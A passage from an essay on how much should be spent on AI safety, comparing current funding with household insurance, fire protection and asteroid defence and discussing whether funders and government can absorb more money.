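So present spending is about half the household rate, or about a hundredth of it, or about a ten-thousandth. Uncertainty about the average premium changes the answer by less than a factor of two, while the choice of what to insure changes it by a factor of almost 5,000. (The comparison is generous to present spending, since the $1.9 billion includes British money and the values in the last two rows are American only.)

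Investment is the easiest of the three to measure, but it is a poor counterpart to the value of the house. A fire policy covers what a fire would destroy, and few people who fear an AI catastrophe are worried mainly about losing data centres. Taking 0.5% of investment works better as a rule of thumb for how much of a project's cost should go on making it safe. Even then, $725 billion may be too large a base. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI* finds that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. If less than half of the new investment serves their systems, 0.5% of that share is under $1.8 billion, which present spending already exceeds.

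GDP is closer to what a severe but survivable catastrophe would put at risk, though it measures a year's income and not the wealth that produces it. For extinction, lives are the right thing to count, but spending at the household rate would then exceed half of US GDP.

That absurd result shows the problem with borrowing the household rate, which reflects the risk to a house. There is no reason to think that AI carries the same risk. Insurers paid out about 59% of their premiums in 2024, so a premium of 0.5% of a house's value reflects expected losses of about 0.3% of that value each year. Applying the 0.5% to lives therefore implicitly assumes that the chance of extinction is about 0.3% a year and that the money would remove all of it. A lower risk or a less effective programme would call for a smaller payment.

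### What Americans pay for protection against fire

Spending on fire protection offers a more direct comparison, because it also goes mostly on prevention and loss reduction. *Total Cost of Fire in the United States* (Zhuang, Payyappalli et al., 2017), a report for the National Fire Protection Association, estimates that fire cost the country $328.5 billion in 2014, or 1.9% of GDP. Losses, including deaths and injuries, made up only $55.4 billion. The other $273.1 billion went on fire departments, fire protection in new buildings, insurance and similar costs. Americans spent almost five dollars on dealing with fire for every dollar they lost to it. These figures exclude wildfires and vehicle fires.

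An earlier NFPA report separates insurance from protection. NFPA's *The Total Cost of Fire in the United States* (2014) lists these core costs for 2011:

- $42.3 billion for local fire departments
- $31.0 billion for fire protection in new buildings
- $20.2 billion for insurance, after subtracting the damage that fires caused
- $14.9 billion of economic losses

Fire departments and building protection together cost $73.3 billion, more than three and a half times the net cost of insurance. That was about 0.47% of GDP. The same share of today's economy would be about $145 billion a year, about 75 times the published spending on AI safety.

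This figure is close to the 0.5% of GDP in the table above only by coincidence, and it doesn't make $155 billion the right budget for AI. American fire departments also answer medical calls, so some of their money isn't spent on fire. And because fires happen every day, a town that cut its fire brigade would soon see the results, whereas a government can ignore AI safety for years without learning whether it made a mistake. The figures do show that a rich country will pay a noticeable share of its income for protection when people can see the danger and the benefit.

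### What Americans pay for protection against asteroids

Asteroids are more like AI in this respect, since nobody alive has seen one destroy a city. The United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024, and about $300 million in 2025. Chevalier uses these amounts to work out what value per life would justify them:

1. Each year there is roughly a 1 in 700,000 chance of an asteroid that could bring down civilisation, and a 1 in 20,000 chance of a smaller "city-killer", which has a 2% chance of hitting the United States. Together these give a risk to Americans of about 2.4 in a million a year.
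2. She guesses that the programme has permanently halved this risk, which is a cut of 12 in a million over ten years.
3. For 340 million people, that saves about 4,100 lives on average.
4. At a generous cost of $3 billion, each life costs about $0.75 million.

The comparable benchmark in Jones's work is $7.5 million, ten times Chevalier's figure. Her figure is probably too low, because the third step treats a city-killer that hits the United States as if it would kill every American. Leaving out the city-killers raises the implied value to about $1.2 million. She also notes that monitoring costs, or a mission that went better than planners expected, would raise it. Even with these adjustments, the value remains below Jones's benchmark.

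Asteroid defense may still receive more money than AI safety relative to the risk. If the chance of extinction from AI is 1% over ten years, or about 1 in 1,000 a year, it is some 400 times the asteroid risk, and proportionate spending on AI safety would be $125 billion a year. If the chance is 1 in 10 million over ten years, as one of Chappell's commenters guessed, the same rule gives about $1.3 million a year, and present spending is far too high. Neither figure accounts for how much the spending reduces the risk. Astronomers can find an asteroid years ahead, and in 2022 NASA showed that it could push one off course. AI safety researchers have no comparable method, so a dollar spent on AI safety probably reduces risk by less.

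### Neglect or low value?

One explanation for low spending is that societies neglect disasters they have never experienced. The history of asteroid defence fits this. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of near-earth objects 140 metres or wider by 2020, but at first provided little money for the search, and serious work on deflecting asteroids began only in 2015. The public doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 60% of American adults gave asteroid defence the highest priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. (An answer to a survey is free, of course, and none of those adults had to give anything up.)

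The other explanation is that people value avoiding extinction less than the formulas imply. If so, the low budgets are not a mistake, and economists should lower their figures to match. But public budgets don't follow any single value per life. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post points out that charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each. The commenter sees strong reasons to invest in AI safety and was questioning only the cost-benefit case built on the value of a statistical life. The comparison also shows that a small budget is weak evidence of what people value. Rich countries leave many of these chances to save lives untaken, and it would be odd to conclude from this that a life is worth less than $5,000.

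Free-riding can keep spending low even when governments neither neglect a risk nor place a low value on survival. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so most of the people NASA protects from a very large asteroid live elsewhere. Chevalier estimates that Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. If each government counts only the benefit to its own citizens, total spending will be too low even if every government values their survival at the full rate.

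For AI, the published total is an even weaker measure of what society wants, because so few people decide it. Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the money, and most of its funds come from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI safety funder bulletin* observes that the large funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence hasn't yet brought in many new donors. Coefficient's commitments also nearly tripled in a year. The value of survival can't have tripled in that time, which suggests that earlier budgets reflected slow reactions more than a settled judgement. Neglect and free-riding therefore explain low spending on AI safety better than a low value of survival does, but they don't show how much higher spending should be.

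The dispute about value also matters less for the present budget than for a much larger one. At $10 million per American life, $1.9 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 1.8 million. At Chevalier's $0.75 million, the reduction has to be about 1 in 134,000. A donor who cares equally about everyone alive, and who could save lives elsewhere for $5,000 each, should require a reduction of about 1 in 21,000. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, the year's work would pass even that last test by removing about a two-hundredth of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10 million should reject the spending on all three tests, because even removing the whole risk would not be enough. These figures are averages for the whole budget, so they don't show that another billion dollars would do as much good as the first.

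### Can the field use more money?

An insurer can double a household's cover by changing a number in the contract, but doubling research funding may not produce twice as much safety if the field lacks good projects or people able to run them.

Coefficient Giving says it has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, claims that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that when Coefficient hires one person fewer, the money that person would have directed usually sits in an account for another year. Coefficient had extended the application deadline because too few people applied. It has a reason to stress the shortage when recruiting, but as a funder it also has little to gain from admitting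 that it can't spend its money.

One unconvinced commenter named five organisations, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars, and asked why, if that works, Coefficient can't do the same. The reply was that some groups want money from other donors, some are waiting for Coefficient to review them, and some could do useful work with more money, but not enough of it to meet Coefficient's standard. The first two are administrative problems that more staff or simpler rules could solve. The third is a sign of diminishing returns, since it means that the next $10 million would do less good than the money already given.

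Recent grants show that the field can at least accept much larger sums. In August 2026 Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than it did in all of 2025. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Another research group, FAR.AI, secured over $30 million in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

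Safety groups can take in more money without producing more safety. Coefficient encourages its grantees to spend more on computing and to raise salaries. More computing can let researchers run experiments they couldn't otherwise run, but a salary that draws a researcher from one safety team to another raises spending without adding a researcher. The best evidence would be a comparison of what groups found before and after they grew, but most of the growth is too recent for that.

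Government has a different problem, which more money would only partly solve. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the US centre struggles to recruit testers who could earn far more in industry. A larger budget would ease that shortage, but the centre's other troubles have little to do with money. According to 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian-language account of Associated Press reporting, it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the centre's officials now report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about their independence. If the centre can't publish its findings, even ten times the budget would do little to inform anyone outside government.

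Donors may soon have much more to give. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that he expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on the companies' own market value. An accident that made their shares collapse could cut the money for safety work just when people most wanted it, a risk insurers avoid by not keeping their reserves in the property they cover.

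Even without such a shock, a large budget would take time to build. The rough formula in the previous section, with ten years of costs included, gave about $56 billion a year for the United States, about 30 times the spending that governments and philanthropists now report. If spending tripled every year, it would take just over three years to reach that level. If staff numbers grew at the same pace, two out of three people in the field would always have less than a year's experience. A government that expected to need a programme of that size would have to begin training people and testing methods years before it could spend the full amount well.
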